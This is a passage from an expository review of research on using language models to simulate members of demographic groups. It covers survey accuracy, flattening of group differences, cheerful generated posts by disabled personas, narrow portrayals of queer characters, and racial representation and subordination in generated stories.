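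Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would not easily overcome misportrayal or flattening while developers keep training on web text with this kind of penalty. The argument is good for misportrayal, because the text still lacks information about who wrote it, but weaker for flattening, which different post-training or different questions might reduce.

### Identity as a fixed trait

A company testing a product may only want a wide range of reactions, not an accurate picture of any group, and it can get that range by giving the model a different identity each time. Wang and colleagues object that such prompts essentialize identity, meaning they treat social categories as fixed, inborn differences between people. GPT-4, for example, was asked to comment on a friend's post about moving to another planet, and it wrote "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a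 white man.

The researchers tested whether models need identity prompts to give varied answers by comparing those prompts with personality types, political leanings, astrological signs and short random profiles that mentioned hobbies and pets. No model needed race, gender, age or disability to produce its widest range of answers. The random profiles produced the most varied answers for three of the four models, although one measure was biased toward them because the answers repeated details from the profiles. Astrological signs and personality types worked well for Wizard Vicuna.

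Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, object to fixed profiles of any kind. A person may be formal at work and joke with friends, and someone who distrusts hospitals may still trust a particular nurse. In Reddit posts by 1,667 people who each posted in three different forums, stable differences between people accounted for only about 1% of the variation in personality scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated these people from fixed profiles, the figure was 91%. Three posts in unrelated forums may reflect the forums more than the writer, so 1% is probably too low for behavior in general. But the gap is very large, and adding a neutral mention of the forum to the prompt only reduced the simulated figure to 80%.

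Harry and Feng also prove a limit on simulating people from fixed profiles. They divide a person's reaction to a situation into the part typical of similar people and a remainder specific to that person. A simulation can use only the profile, the situation and random noise. If neither the profile nor the choice of situation contains information about the remainder, the simulation's output cannot correlate with the remainder, however large the model is. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because a profile based on a long interview might well record how someone behaves in different settings.

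They extend the proof to profiles that leak a little information. If the profile leaks ε₁ and the situation leaks ε₂, and no reaction deviates by more than *M*, then the covariance between the simulated and real remainders is at most

4*M*² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2).

However, two quantities that never exceed *M* cannot have a covariance above *M*² anyway. The formula gives *M*² once the total leak reaches 0.125 in natural units, less than a fifth of the information in a coin toss, so it adds no further limit for larger leaks. The result is therefore most relevant to short demographic profiles, which most silicon samples use.

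A second test used a published survey in which 829 Black adults in the United States rated advertisements for clinical trials. The survey found that an advertisement about managing blood pressure appealed less to people with high or low trust in the healthcare system than to people in between. The researchers checked whether simulated respondents reproduced the direction of six such effects. Simulated respondents with fixed profiles got five right, but none after the researchers added one sentence describing the advertisement's theme. Guessing would get three right on average, so the first result may have been luck. Harry and Feng's design, which selects an active identity for each situation, got two right. At every level of trust, its simulated respondents also liked the blood-pressure advertisement less than one about contributing to science, an effect the real survey did not find.

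### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested whether models' predictions reflect a person's own views or mainly the demographic label. They used two US surveys with a total of 2,513 respondents, one by the Pew Research Center on economic inequality and one on national identity. Eleven open models received eight of a person's real answers and predicted the others. Some prompts also included that person's demographic record, while others included a stranger's.

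When the models were given a stranger's record, their predictions followed the label in the prompt. In the Pew survey, respondents earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. The typical model predicted a gap of 51 points between people labeled with those incomes, but only 2 points between people who actually had them. Across all questions, the models reproduced 36% of the real group differences when the researchers sorted people by the label in the prompt, and 12% when they sorted them by their actual characteristics.

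Even with the correct record, the models typically shrank differences between groups to about a fifth of their real size. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. The models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models had atheists saying so more often. Respondents of Mexican origin placed more importance on American ancestry than those of English origin, but six models showed the opposite.

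The language models reproduced 76% of group differences on facts such as savings and debts, but only 22% on attitudes. A simple statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively, but it was trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions, which do not exist for a new survey. Larger language models did better than smaller ones, but the best, including commercial models such as GPT-6.1 Terra, reproduced only about 60% of the Pew differences, compared with 82% for the statistical model.

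Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that language models exaggerated how much identity determines opinion. They tested two Claude and two Llama models on a US survey and on a survey of values in 63 countries. In one example, politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another, equally large group support a policy. The gap is 20 points, and group membership explains 4% of the variation. If a model gives 0% and 10%, the gap is half as large, but group membership explains 5% of the variation because answers within each group hardly differ. This can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues also found gaps that were two to four times too large. The studies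 also used different prompts. Chen and colleagues included only demographic facts, whereas Wang, Shan and Ku also supplied real answers. They also averaged the models' probabilities for every option, noting that drawing a single answer per person can turn a common view into a nearly unanimous one.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that language models reproduced some identity effects at about the right size. They had 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, answer 68 questions about work in the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees. Changing a profile from non-manager to manager shifted the answers about as much as the two groups differed in reality. Changing the gender had very little effect, and the real employees' answers did not differ significantly by gender. The study did not test race, disability or sexuality.

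The simulated employees used a narrower part of the answer scale, and their answers were too consistent with one another. On an index of similarity to the full human sample, the best language model scored 0.81, while the same 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies how often people give each answer and how their answers correlate, scored 0.82 without a language model. It was fitted only to other employees' answers.

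Researchers also use models to study what people think about minorities. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups, each combining several identities. The models rated marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and white, heterosexual, non-transgender men more positively. A model may therefore rate a group harshly even though the personas it generates for that group are flattering. On disability, race, nationality, language and social class, the models' accuracy also varied too much between groups to meet the paper's fairness threshold.

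### Pilot studies and sensitive research

Supporters of silicon samples point out that some people are very hard to survey. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists small minorities among the groups that simulation might make accessible, and notes that simulated respondents never tire of long questionnaires. It also describes a more cautious approach, in which researchers use simulations to choose hypotheses and then test them on people. Wang and colleagues likewise accept simulation as a supplement in pilot studies, or where human participation would be too expensive or distressing.

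How well language models can replace participants in a pilot study depends on what the pilot is for. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people judged the accuracy of political headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects, but they did not reliably reproduce the size of the effects or how much they varied between groups. These errors might be acceptable in a pilot that only tests whether a question is worth asking, but not in one used to choose a sample size, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect. If the simulation doubles the effect, researchers will recruit a quarter of the people they need.

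Sparing people distress is a stronger reason to use models, but distressing topics often concern prejudice, where Khan and colleagues found distorted ratings. In *Cheap science, real harm*, Birhane discusses a United Nations University proposal to simulate refugees in Chad and eastern Sudan. The proposal's stated aims include collecting data quickly in dangerous places and avoiding bias from interpreters. Birhane objects that models trained mostly on Western text reduce such people to stereotypes, so using the models to add diversity excludes the people they are supposed to represent. The essay does not test the simulated refugees, which would require interviewing real refugees at least once.

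### Names, temperature and human answers

Wang and colleagues tried replacing group labels with names, two for each combination of Black or white and man or woman. The names often reduced misportrayal without removing it. They did not help with Black men on Llama-2, and they helped less for white people.

The prompts with names and those with labels also differed in wording. The first told the model to "Speak exactly like you are" that person, while the second asked for the perspective of someone living in America. In a separate check, this difference noticeably changed GPT-3.5's answers and slightly changed Llama-2's, but made little difference to GPT-4's. GPT-4's improvement is therefore better evidence that names help than the results from the other two models.

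Raising the temperature did not solve flattening. Murthy and colleagues found that adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than either personas or temperature did, though still not to human levels. But this variety has no connection to what members of a group actually disagree about.

Wang, Shan and Ku cite a method that uses a small set of human answers to correct a model's predictions. It can restore valid estimates for a population as a whole. They suggest it may also help with comparisons between groups, but did not test this. To correct an estimate for a small minority, researchers would still need to recruit some of its members.

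## Generated posts and conversations of disabled and queer people

Social media posts show which subjects people raise on their own, whereas in a survey the researchers choose the questions. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that three language models wrote in the role of disabled people.

### Real and generated posts about disability

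The real posts came from six Reddit forums, one about disability in general and the others about autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and depression. A language model filtered out posts by relatives, doctors and other outsiders, and three annotators checked a random sample of what remained. The final set contained about 1,250 posts, all from 2024 or earlier.

GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B generated the posts. Each prompt told the model to imagine being, for example, "a person with blindness" and to write a post introducing itself and doing one other thing, such as describing the day's emotions or asking the community a question. Six identities and six activities gave 36 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of 360 posts per model. Each model also wrote 360 posts as simply "a person".

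A program called VADER rated the tone of each post from the words in it, and a second program looked for signs of depression.

| Writer | Positive posts | Signs of moderate depression | Signs of severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | none | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.4% | 4.2% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | between the other two models | one post | none |
| Reddit users | 47% | 26.3% | 20.4% |

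The tone ratings are crude. On a scale from −1 to +1, any post above 0.05 counted as positive, whether it was mildly upbeat or ecstatic. Only two posts in the study were rated neutral.

The depression figures are harder to dismiss. Each model wrote 60 posts as a person with depression. The program found no signs of depression in any of GPT-4o mini's posts and found them in 15 of Gemini's. Even if all 15 were among the 60 written as a person with depression, three quarters of those 60 had none. On Reddit, the depression forum supplied only 204 posts, and at least a third of the posts from the other five forums must also have shown signs of depression.

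Bombieri and colleagues also used the Fightin' Words statistics behind the marked-words method to find the words that distinguished the real posts from the generated ones, keeping only words that a published list links to an emotion. "Job", "pain", "school", "doctor" and "money" were typical of the real posts, while "share", "community", "journey", "inclusion" and "grateful" were typical of the generated ones. The top two generated words, "share" and "community", partly echo the prompts, which asked for posts "sharing" experiences or asking "the community" a question, but the prompts did not mention gratitude, journeys or inclusion.

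Many generated posts also moved from a challenge through personal growth to acceptance, whereas real posts often described exhaustion or frustration and ended there. One autistic Reddit user wrote, "I'm so close to a meltdown at all times", and drew no lesson from it.

Posts written as "a person" were also almost all positive, describing hikes, espresso and homemade pasta. Mentioning a disability mainly changed the subject matter: posts had less about work and leisure and more about overcoming difficulties. "Career", "productivity", "festival", "sunset" and "dinner" distinguished the posts of unspecified people, while "accessible", "proud", "struggle" and "victory" distinguished those of disabled people. Among the distinctive words for disabled people, 39% of emotional associations were negative, compared with 21% for unspecified people.

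### Idealization, toxic positivity and overcompensation

Bombieri and colleagues use three terms for positive text that misleads. One is positive idealization, which means giving members of a group only flattering traits. For example, one of Gemini's posts describes an autistic person as having "unique perspectives and talents", a strong capacity for focus and an eye for detail.

Toxic positivity means using cheerful language to deny or play down hardship, as if optimism could make up for injustice. For example, a post GPT-4o mini generated in the voice of a blind person mentions that access is still unequal, but names no specific obstacle and concludes that "connection is powerful, no matter the circumstances".

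Overcompensation occurs when a model exaggerates praise to avoid negative bias. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes a likely example from earlier research, in which ChatGPT evaluated two résumés that were identical except that one included disability-related content. ChatGPT often added overly positive statements about that candidate while subtly playing down the same person's experience. Calling this overcompensation assumes a cause that the generated text alone cannot confirm.

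*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) found the same mixture of praise and doubt in 2,820 conversations between imaginary hiring managers. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, wrote the conversations about applicants for teaching or software development jobs. Of one autistic applicant, Gemini wrote, "We could be looking at someone who writes bug-free code." Other conversations treated a blind teacher as an inspiration to pupils. Disability scholars use the term "inspiration porn" for using disabled people mainly to motivate others. Llama 3.1 had a manager ask how a blind woman would manage a classroom at all.

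A version of GPT-5 checked the conversations for eight kinds of harm and found at least one in 99.7% of those about disabled applicants. It also found harm in 43.3% of conversations about an applicant with no stated identity, so the definitions are broad. For example, the remark that "with the right tools" a disabled person can be as productive as anyone else counts as harm. Four widely used toxicity and safety filters flagged none of the conversations.

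### Barriers that cheerful text leaves out

Disability scholars use the term "medical model" for the view that a disability is a personal deficit to correct. In the social model, disability comes from the interaction between a person's impairment and barriers such as stairs, prejudice or official rules. A story that ends in self-acceptance doesn't fit either model well, but it is especially unhelpful to someone looking for barriers, because only the person's attitude changes.

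Words typical of the Reddit posts include "afford", "income", "benefit", "denied", "lawyer" and "homeless". If a benefits office tested a new application form on real disabled applicants, one might report that the form requires a medical assessment she can't afford, or that an earlier claim failed because a letter arrived in a format she couldn't read. Generated users who are grateful for their supportive community would not reveal these problems, and managers could take their cheerful answers as evidence that the service works.

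Trainee therapists face a similar problem when they practice on simulated patients. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b, as patients with depression. Each model used two prompting systems and talked to another model playing the therapist. The researchers compared these conversations with ones between people.

In the human conversations, over 40% of patients were describing their problems without much reflection at every point in the first 16 turns. Simulated patients began to leave this stage around the third turn, and positive messages had increased rapidly by the fourth. The simulated patients wrote 64 to 319 words per message, depending on the model and prompting system, while people wrote 18. Twenty mental health professionals reviewed samples, and some described the less realistic patients as too articulate and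 too quick to propose solutions. A trainee who practices on such patients may expect real ones to improve within minutes.

### Reddit posts as a standard

The share of real posts with a negative tone (53%) does not show how disabled people feel in general, because people do not post at random. Someone who has just lost a job or received a diagnosis has more reason to write to a disability forum than someone whose week has gone well. Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums' descriptions invite people to share experiences and make friends, not just to complain, but that does not make the posts representative.

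The tasks also differed, since the models had to write self-introductions, which are usually upbeat, while Reddit users wrote whatever they wanted, often to ask for advice. The study didn't include Reddit posts by non-disabled people, so it can't show whether the models distort disabled people's posts more than everyone else's. No disabled people judged the generated posts.

These objections weaken the comparison more than they weaken the finding about the generated text. No plausible sample of disabled people would be positive 99.7% of the time, and a post by someone with depression should sometimes sound depressed. The comparison of generated personas with survey participants' self-descriptions found a similar but smaller gap in tone, and those participants weren't writing to a support forum. Hoang and colleagues' human conversations also avoid the forum problem, but they came from crowd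 workers and actors rather than patients in therapy.

### Queer characters in everyday conversations

Generated text about queer people is often less cheerful. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemma 3, which was asked about holiday plans. Playing a cisgender (not transgender) man, the model described a small gathering with his parents and siblings. Playing a gay man, it described an aunt who had asked at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

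Neither answer is objectionable, and many gay men could tell such a story. It becomes a problem if gay characters tell it whenever someone asks about the holidays. Ghosal and colleagues distinguish this from stereotyping, which assigns an attribute to a group, such as working in activism to queer people. A narrow representation limits the situations and experiences that a group's members may have. A gay character could be an accountant with no stereotypical traits and still never discuss ordinary things like a train delay.

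The researchers tested four models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, gpt-oss-120b and, in a 2026 revision, Qwen3.5. The models took part in five kinds of conversation: renting a home, seeing a doctor, chatting with a friend, requesting or writing a recommendation letter, and talking at work. Each prompt named a queer identity such as "trans woman", an explicitly non-queer identity such as "straight man", or only "man", "woman" or "person". The queer identities did not include bisexual people. Each model wrote 18,600 responses for each kind of conversation.

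### How topic divergence works

Topic divergence measures how differently two groups' responses are spread across topics. Its calculation has five steps.

1. Remove words that name the identity from all the responses for one model and one kind of conversation.
2. Use a program called BERTopic to sort responses with similar content into topics of at least 150 responses each.
3. Calculate the share of each group's responses that falls into each topic. Call these shares *P* for one group and *Q* for the other, and let *M* be their average.
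4. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*), where Σ means adding up over all topics. The result is 0 if the groups have identical shares and 1 if they have no topic in common.
5. Shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate. If the real score is higher than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose conversations at work have only two topics, workload and conflict over identity. Employees whose identity is unspecified talk about workload 95% of the time and identity 5% of the time, while queer employees do so 70% and 30% of the time. The averages are 82.5% and 17.5%. The first sum is 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.825) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.175), or 0.103. The second sum is 0.067, so the divergence is 0.085. That is low on a scale up to 1, although queer employees discuss identity six times as often.

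In the study, queer responses differed significantly from both other groups' responses for every model and every kind of conversation. Because BERTopic creates new topics each time, the scores cannot show which model or kind of conversation is worst, nor do they show whether a difference concerns identity. For gpt-oss-120b, some of the topics that distinguish queer responses have keywords such as "disallowed" and "policy", which suggest refusals or comments about rules rather than conversation.

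The researchers therefore examined the topics and words most typical of each group. Queer characters discussed pronouns and discrimination more often, while non-queer characters kept to the subject at hand. Generated medical conversations with queer patients turned disproportionately to sexual health or gender transition. Transgender patients report the same experience with real doctors, who may ask about their transition during visits for something unrelated. Researchers call this "trans broken arm syndrome". The recommendation letters shared many themes across the three groups, so a model can mention an identity without making it the main subject.

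Ghosal and colleagues also asked LGBTQ+ raters to guess whether a character was queer after the identity words had been removed. Three raters judged each of 204 texts from Gemma and 204 from Llama, half of them about queer characters. The researchers assumed that some texts gave no clue, leaving raters to guess at random, and estimated how many did give one. They estimated that 38% of Gemma's texts about queer characters and 74% of Llama's gave a clue, and that raters almost always recognized these characters as queer. The estimates for texts about non-queer characters were too unstable for a firm comparison.

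### Warmth, competence and hardship

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) used the stereotype content model from social psychology. According to this model, people judge groups mainly on warmth (whether they seem kind and trustworthy) and competence (whether they seem capable). Groups seen as low on both tend to attract contempt, neglect and harassment.

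Researchers asked 97 people and three models, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2, how society views seven groups. People rated nonbinary people lowest on both dimensions. The models gave higher ratings overall, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 placed the groups in much the same relative positions as people did, so favorable ratings can still preserve a hierarchy.

In August 2024, the three models also wrote descriptions and stories about members of each group. The researchers extracted the nouns, verbs and adjectives and checked them against a published dictionary of words related to warmth and competence. If a word was missing from the dictionary, they used embeddings to measure how close its meaning was to a list of warm or competent words. This method is imprecise because opposites such as "kind" and "cruel" appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings.

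The word counts matched the survey less closely than the ratings did, but the groups' relative scores on competence were similar. All three models often used words about struggle when writing about nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians. In the stories, a nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", a lesbian faced discrimination throughout her life, and villagers condemned a bisexual character as "a deviant".

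Genre may explain part of this. In both the stories and the social media introductions, the model built the text around the one fact it was given about the person. A story needs a conflict, and when the prompt gives only a character's sexuality, the obvious conflict is about that. A social media introduction doesn't need one, which may be why the disabled posters sounded so happy.

### Psychoticism and LGBTQ+ personas

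In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of personality questionnaire answers that GPT-4o had generated for an earlier study, and asked them to invent a person to match each set. The prompts did not assign the characters an identity, so the models had to choose each person's gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, politics, age, job and location. The researchers then changed the answers to maximize the score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior, and left the other traits unchanged.

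| Model | LGBTQ+ personas, original answers | LGBTQ+ personas, highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |

Most of the new LGBTQ+ personas were nonbinary. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to being LGBTQ+, and they warn that the models may be treating these identities as pathological. A milder explanation is that GPT-4o and Claude may have associated the answers with unconventional people rather than dangerous ones, and then associated being unconventional with being queer, which is still a stereotype. This would fit the other effects of the same change, which raised the share of GPT-4o's personas who were politically progressive from 35% to 98% and produced more people in creative jobs. Anyone who used such personas to study antisocial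 behavior would have a sample made up almost entirely of LGBTQ+ people.

The other three models, GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models, barely changed, but they were hardly more accurate, since they produced almost no LGBTQ+ people from the original answers.

### How much hardship to include

If generated disabled people are too happy, a developer might train the model to mention more hardship, but this can lead to the problem seen in the queer characters. A model that brings up rejection in every conversation defines people by their suffering, which members of the group may find as tiresome as constant praise. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that some disabled people would like to appear as models of resilience, while others would feel this disrespects their pain.

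Ghosal and colleagues propose a standard that avoids choosing one tone for everyone. Under it, queer characters should have the full range of ordinary experiences, except where evidence shows that queer people's lives differ. They cite research finding that queer people in India face more discrimination at work, so a model should mention discrimination more often for queer employees there when asked about it, but not when asked about a deadline.

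The standard is hard to apply without knowing how often the subject comes up in real conversations. *Unequal Voices* compares generated groups only with one another. If queer people do talk about family conflict more often when a friend asks about the holidays, some divergence would be accurate, and a score of zero would mean that the model had left something out. The Reddit study includes human text, but from forums where disability is the topic. A better test would collect answers to the same everyday questions from both group members and models, then compare how often each subject appears, giving equal weight to subjects such as benefits appeals and dinner.

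### Safety training as a cause of the cheerfulness

Bombieri and colleagues suggest that post-training and other safeguards cause the positive tone, because developers teach models to avoid anything offensive or controversial. Research they cite gives this some support: older models such as BERT and GPT-2 associated disability with negative or toxic language, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about it more positively. But newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, and *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* did not test any model without its post-training.

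Other studies have compared models before and after post-training, though not on posts by disabled people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that the version without post-training predicted human behavior better in almost every pair, although the average difference was small. This supports the idea that post-training makes models less human-like, but it does not show that it makes them more cheerful.

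*OptimismBench* (2026) measured optimism directly in models' forecasts. Post-training made all four Llama models 15 to 41 percentage points more optimistic and all five Qwen models 6 to 16 points more pessimistic. A model from Mistral also became slightly more pessimistic, yet Mistral's Mixtral wrote almost only positive posts as a disabled person. Forecasting and writing posts as a persona are different tasks, but these results make it unlikely that post-training always pushes models in the same direction.

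External safety filters seem to matter less for tone. Gemini refused about a third of Ostrow and Lopez's prompts until they turned off its safety settings. For the prompts it had already answered, turning them off changed the text little. These settings only block certain requests or answers, and turning them off does not undo what the model learned in post-training.

Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training limited models' ability to imitate depressed speech, but in their own tests the choice of prompting system affected realism more than the choice of model. Larger models were not reliably better. *Eeyore* (2025) describes a model trained on conversations about depression, with experts guiding the choice of data and judging the answers. The model imitated depressed people's language more authentically than the leading alternatives. Post-training may therefore be one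 cause of the cheerfulness, but developers can also use it to make simulated patients more realistic.

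## Who appears in generated stories when no group is named

The prompts in the studies described so far usually specified an identity, but many ordinary requests don't. When a teacher asks a chatbot for a short story about a student who is good at science, without mentioning race, gender or sexuality, the model fills in those details, often just by choosing a name and a pronoun. To find patterns in these choices, researchers request the same story hundreds or thousands of times and count who appears in it.

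### Half a million American stories

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words between August and November 2023. The stories came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The prompts covered 50 everyday situations: 15 in classrooms, 15 at work, and 20 between romantic partners, friends or siblings.

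Each situation had two versions. A neutral prompt might ask for a story about an American student who excels in science class. Its counterpart asked for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". The researchers call the mentor's role dominant and the struggling student's role subordinate. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times.

The researchers inferred each character's gender from pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and words such as "boyfriend". They trained a version of GPT-3.5 on 150 hand-labeled stories to extract these words and the characters' names. In a test on 4,600 stories, about 98% of what it extracted was correct. In the romantic stories, the researchers also inferred sexuality from the genders of the two partners. This method counts a bisexual woman with a boyfriend as straight and a nonbinary person who uses "she" as a woman.

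### Inferring race from a first name

About 91% of the stories referred to people by first name only, so Shieh and colleagues had to infer race from that name. They used Florida's voter registration records, in which 27 million people report their own race. Under their method, called fractional counting, if 72.3% of the Marias in the records are Hispanic, each Maria in a story adds 0.723 to the count of Hispanic characters and the rest to the counts for other groups. Assigning every Maria to the Hispanic group would overcount Hispanic characters, and Black men called John would be left out if every John were counted as white.

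The Florida records have no category for Middle Eastern and North African people or for Pacific Islanders. For these groups, the researchers used Wikipedia to find the names of people from a list of countries. The US census had no Middle Eastern category either, which makes the figures for that group the least certain in the study.

### The representation ratio

The first measure divides a group's share of the characters in neutral stories by its share of the US population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. Suppose 5 of 100 characters are named Maria and the other 95 have names whose bearers are 3% Hispanic.

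1. The Marias contribute 5 × 0.723, or 3.6 characters.
2. The others contribute 95 × 0.03, or 2.9 characters.
3. Hispanic characters therefore make up about 6.5% of the total.
4. Hispanic people are about 19% of the US population, so the ratio is 6.5/19, or 0.34.

In the study, the share of characters who were white ranged from 71.0% in GPT-3.5's classroom stories to 84.1% in PaLM 2's relationship stories, or 1.20 to 1.42 times the census figure of 59.3%. For every other racial group, the median ratio of story share to census share across the five models was below 1 in all three kinds of story. The lowest was 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work.

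Queer characters were rarer still. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about a couple other than a man and a woman. Nonbinary characters had a median ratio of 0.10, and they made up less than 0.5% of characters in every model's stories except GPT-3.5's, where they reached 3.9% in classroom stories. Most nonbinary characters had names typical of white people.

### How name errors affect the ratio

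Fractional counting is accurate on average for people drawn at random from Florida's voters, but a language model does not choose names at random from that group. It used "Sarah" in about one in six of the neutral classroom stories. In Florida, 88% of the men named John are white. If a thousand stories each featured a John and gave no other hint of race, the method would count 880 white characters and 120 characters of other races, although no reader would notice those 120. A cast entirely of Johns would have a white representation ratio of only 1.48. The reported ratios of up to 1.42 are close to that, so the method probably understates how white the stories seem to a reader.

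For small groups, the error can go the other way. Many Native Americans have the same first names as other Americans. If Native Americans made up 1.3% of the country but only 0.3% of the voter records, and had no distinctive names, a representative set of stories would count as about 0.3% Native American, a ratio of 0.23. The auditor would then report an omission that did not exist. Almost no names in the stories had more than a 10% likelihood of being Native American, but few first names would pass that threshold in Florida, so this finding is weak evidence about the models.

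Such errors matter less for larger groups with more distinctive names, such as Hispanic Americans. They also matter less in comparisons between two roles in the same stories, because a given name is counted the same way in both.

### The subordination ratio

The second measure divides a group's share of the subordinate characters by its share of the dominant ones. The five models generated 75,000 stories from the classroom prompts with two roles. The struggling student was named Maria in 13,580 of them (18.1%), and the star student was named Maria in 364 (0.49%), so the ratio for the name is about 37. The table gives the counts for some of the most common names that are strongly associated with one group.

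| Name | Associated group | Student who excels (neutral) | Star student | Struggling student | Subordination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | Hispanic | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Hispanic | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
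| Priya | Asian | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 0 | 134 | none (division by zero) |

Characters from these minority groups appeared much more often in stories where someone needed help. The two exceptions, Amari and Priya, were star students only in PaLM 2's stories. In the stories about work, Priya was in the subordinate role 490 times and never in the dominant one.

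For a broader test, the researchers calculated the ratio separately for each combination of model, kind of story, race and gender. To avoid relying on one definition of a "Black name" or an "Asian name", they repeated the calculation at every likelihood threshold from 1% to 100% and took the median. The median was above 1, which indicates subordination, in 104 of the 120 combinations for Asian, Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters, and in 1 of the 30 for white characters.

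The largest ratios in the study are less precise than they look. Claude's ratio for Hispanic male students was 1,308.6. Shieh and colleagues report in a 2025 summary of the study that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. A second star student named Juan would have halved the ratio. The direction of the effect is certain, but the difference between a ratio of 300 and one of 1,300 means little. The thousands of stories also aren't independent evidence, because each model kept reusing a few names.

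The prompts may explain part of the result. In the examples the paper prints, only the dominant character is described as "American", as when an American doctor treats a patient or an American software developer mentors a new employee. A model could infer from this that the other character is not American, and many of the stories fit that reading. Ahmed is a student from Cairo, and Priya has just arrived from India. A fairer test would have asked for two American students. But the wording of the prompts cannot explain why the name Jamal, which is common among Black Americans, went to a struggling student five times as often as to a star student. It also cannot explain why foreign characters came from places like Egypt and India, since a foreigner could also be a Canadian named John.

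### Foreigners, saviors and Native Americans

The researchers also read a sample of the stories and categorized the stereotypes they found, because counts do not show what happens to the characters. The most common stereotype for Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters was the "perpetual foreigner", a character who has problems because of language or culture. In a story by Claude, John is the best student in his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who recently moved from Mexico and is failing Spanish, her native language.

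Another stereotype was the "white savior", whose generosity is the point of the story. Claude wrote about a social worker named Sara who arranges food deliveries and a payment plan with the power company for Jamal, an unemployed father of three. Jamal thanks her, and she replies that helping people is her calling. The story doesn't mention anything Jamal did for himself. The researchers chose these examples as representative but did not count how often each stereotype occurred across the half million stories.

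Llama 2 produced only 32 stories about money in which a nonbinary character named Alex had a partner, and Alex depended on the partner for support in all of them. In the 14,282 stories where the couple was a man and a woman, the man was the provider 66% of the time.

First names could not identify Native American characters, so the researchers searched the stories for terms such as "Native American" and "Inuit." "Native American" appeared only 109 times, and 68 of those referred to a topic that students were studying in history or other classes. In the stories about relationships, Native American characters were dominant 19 times and subordinate 8 times, a subordination ratio of 0.42, which is lower than John's in the classroom stories. Yet in 18 of the 19 dominant portrayals, the character was teaching someone an old craft. In one, Dale sits under an ancient oak and shows his friend Jon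 from New York how to make dream catchers while telling tales of his ancestors. "Inuit" appeared 13 times, 12 of them describing a sick patient. One patient, an elder in Alaska, never speaks and thanks the doctor with a smile. The story calls the doctor American, which implies that the Alaskan patient is not.

A search for labels misses any Native American character the story does not label. If that character is a dentist named Elizabeth, a reader would miss her too. When these models made a character visibly Native American, it was nearly always because the plot was about heritage, history or hardship.

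Shieh and colleagues argue that such stories harm readers. They cite research on stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a stereotype about their group worsens their performance. Their own study didn't test any readers, so it can't show whether a story about Maria has this effect on a Hispanic student.

### Caste and religion in Indian stories

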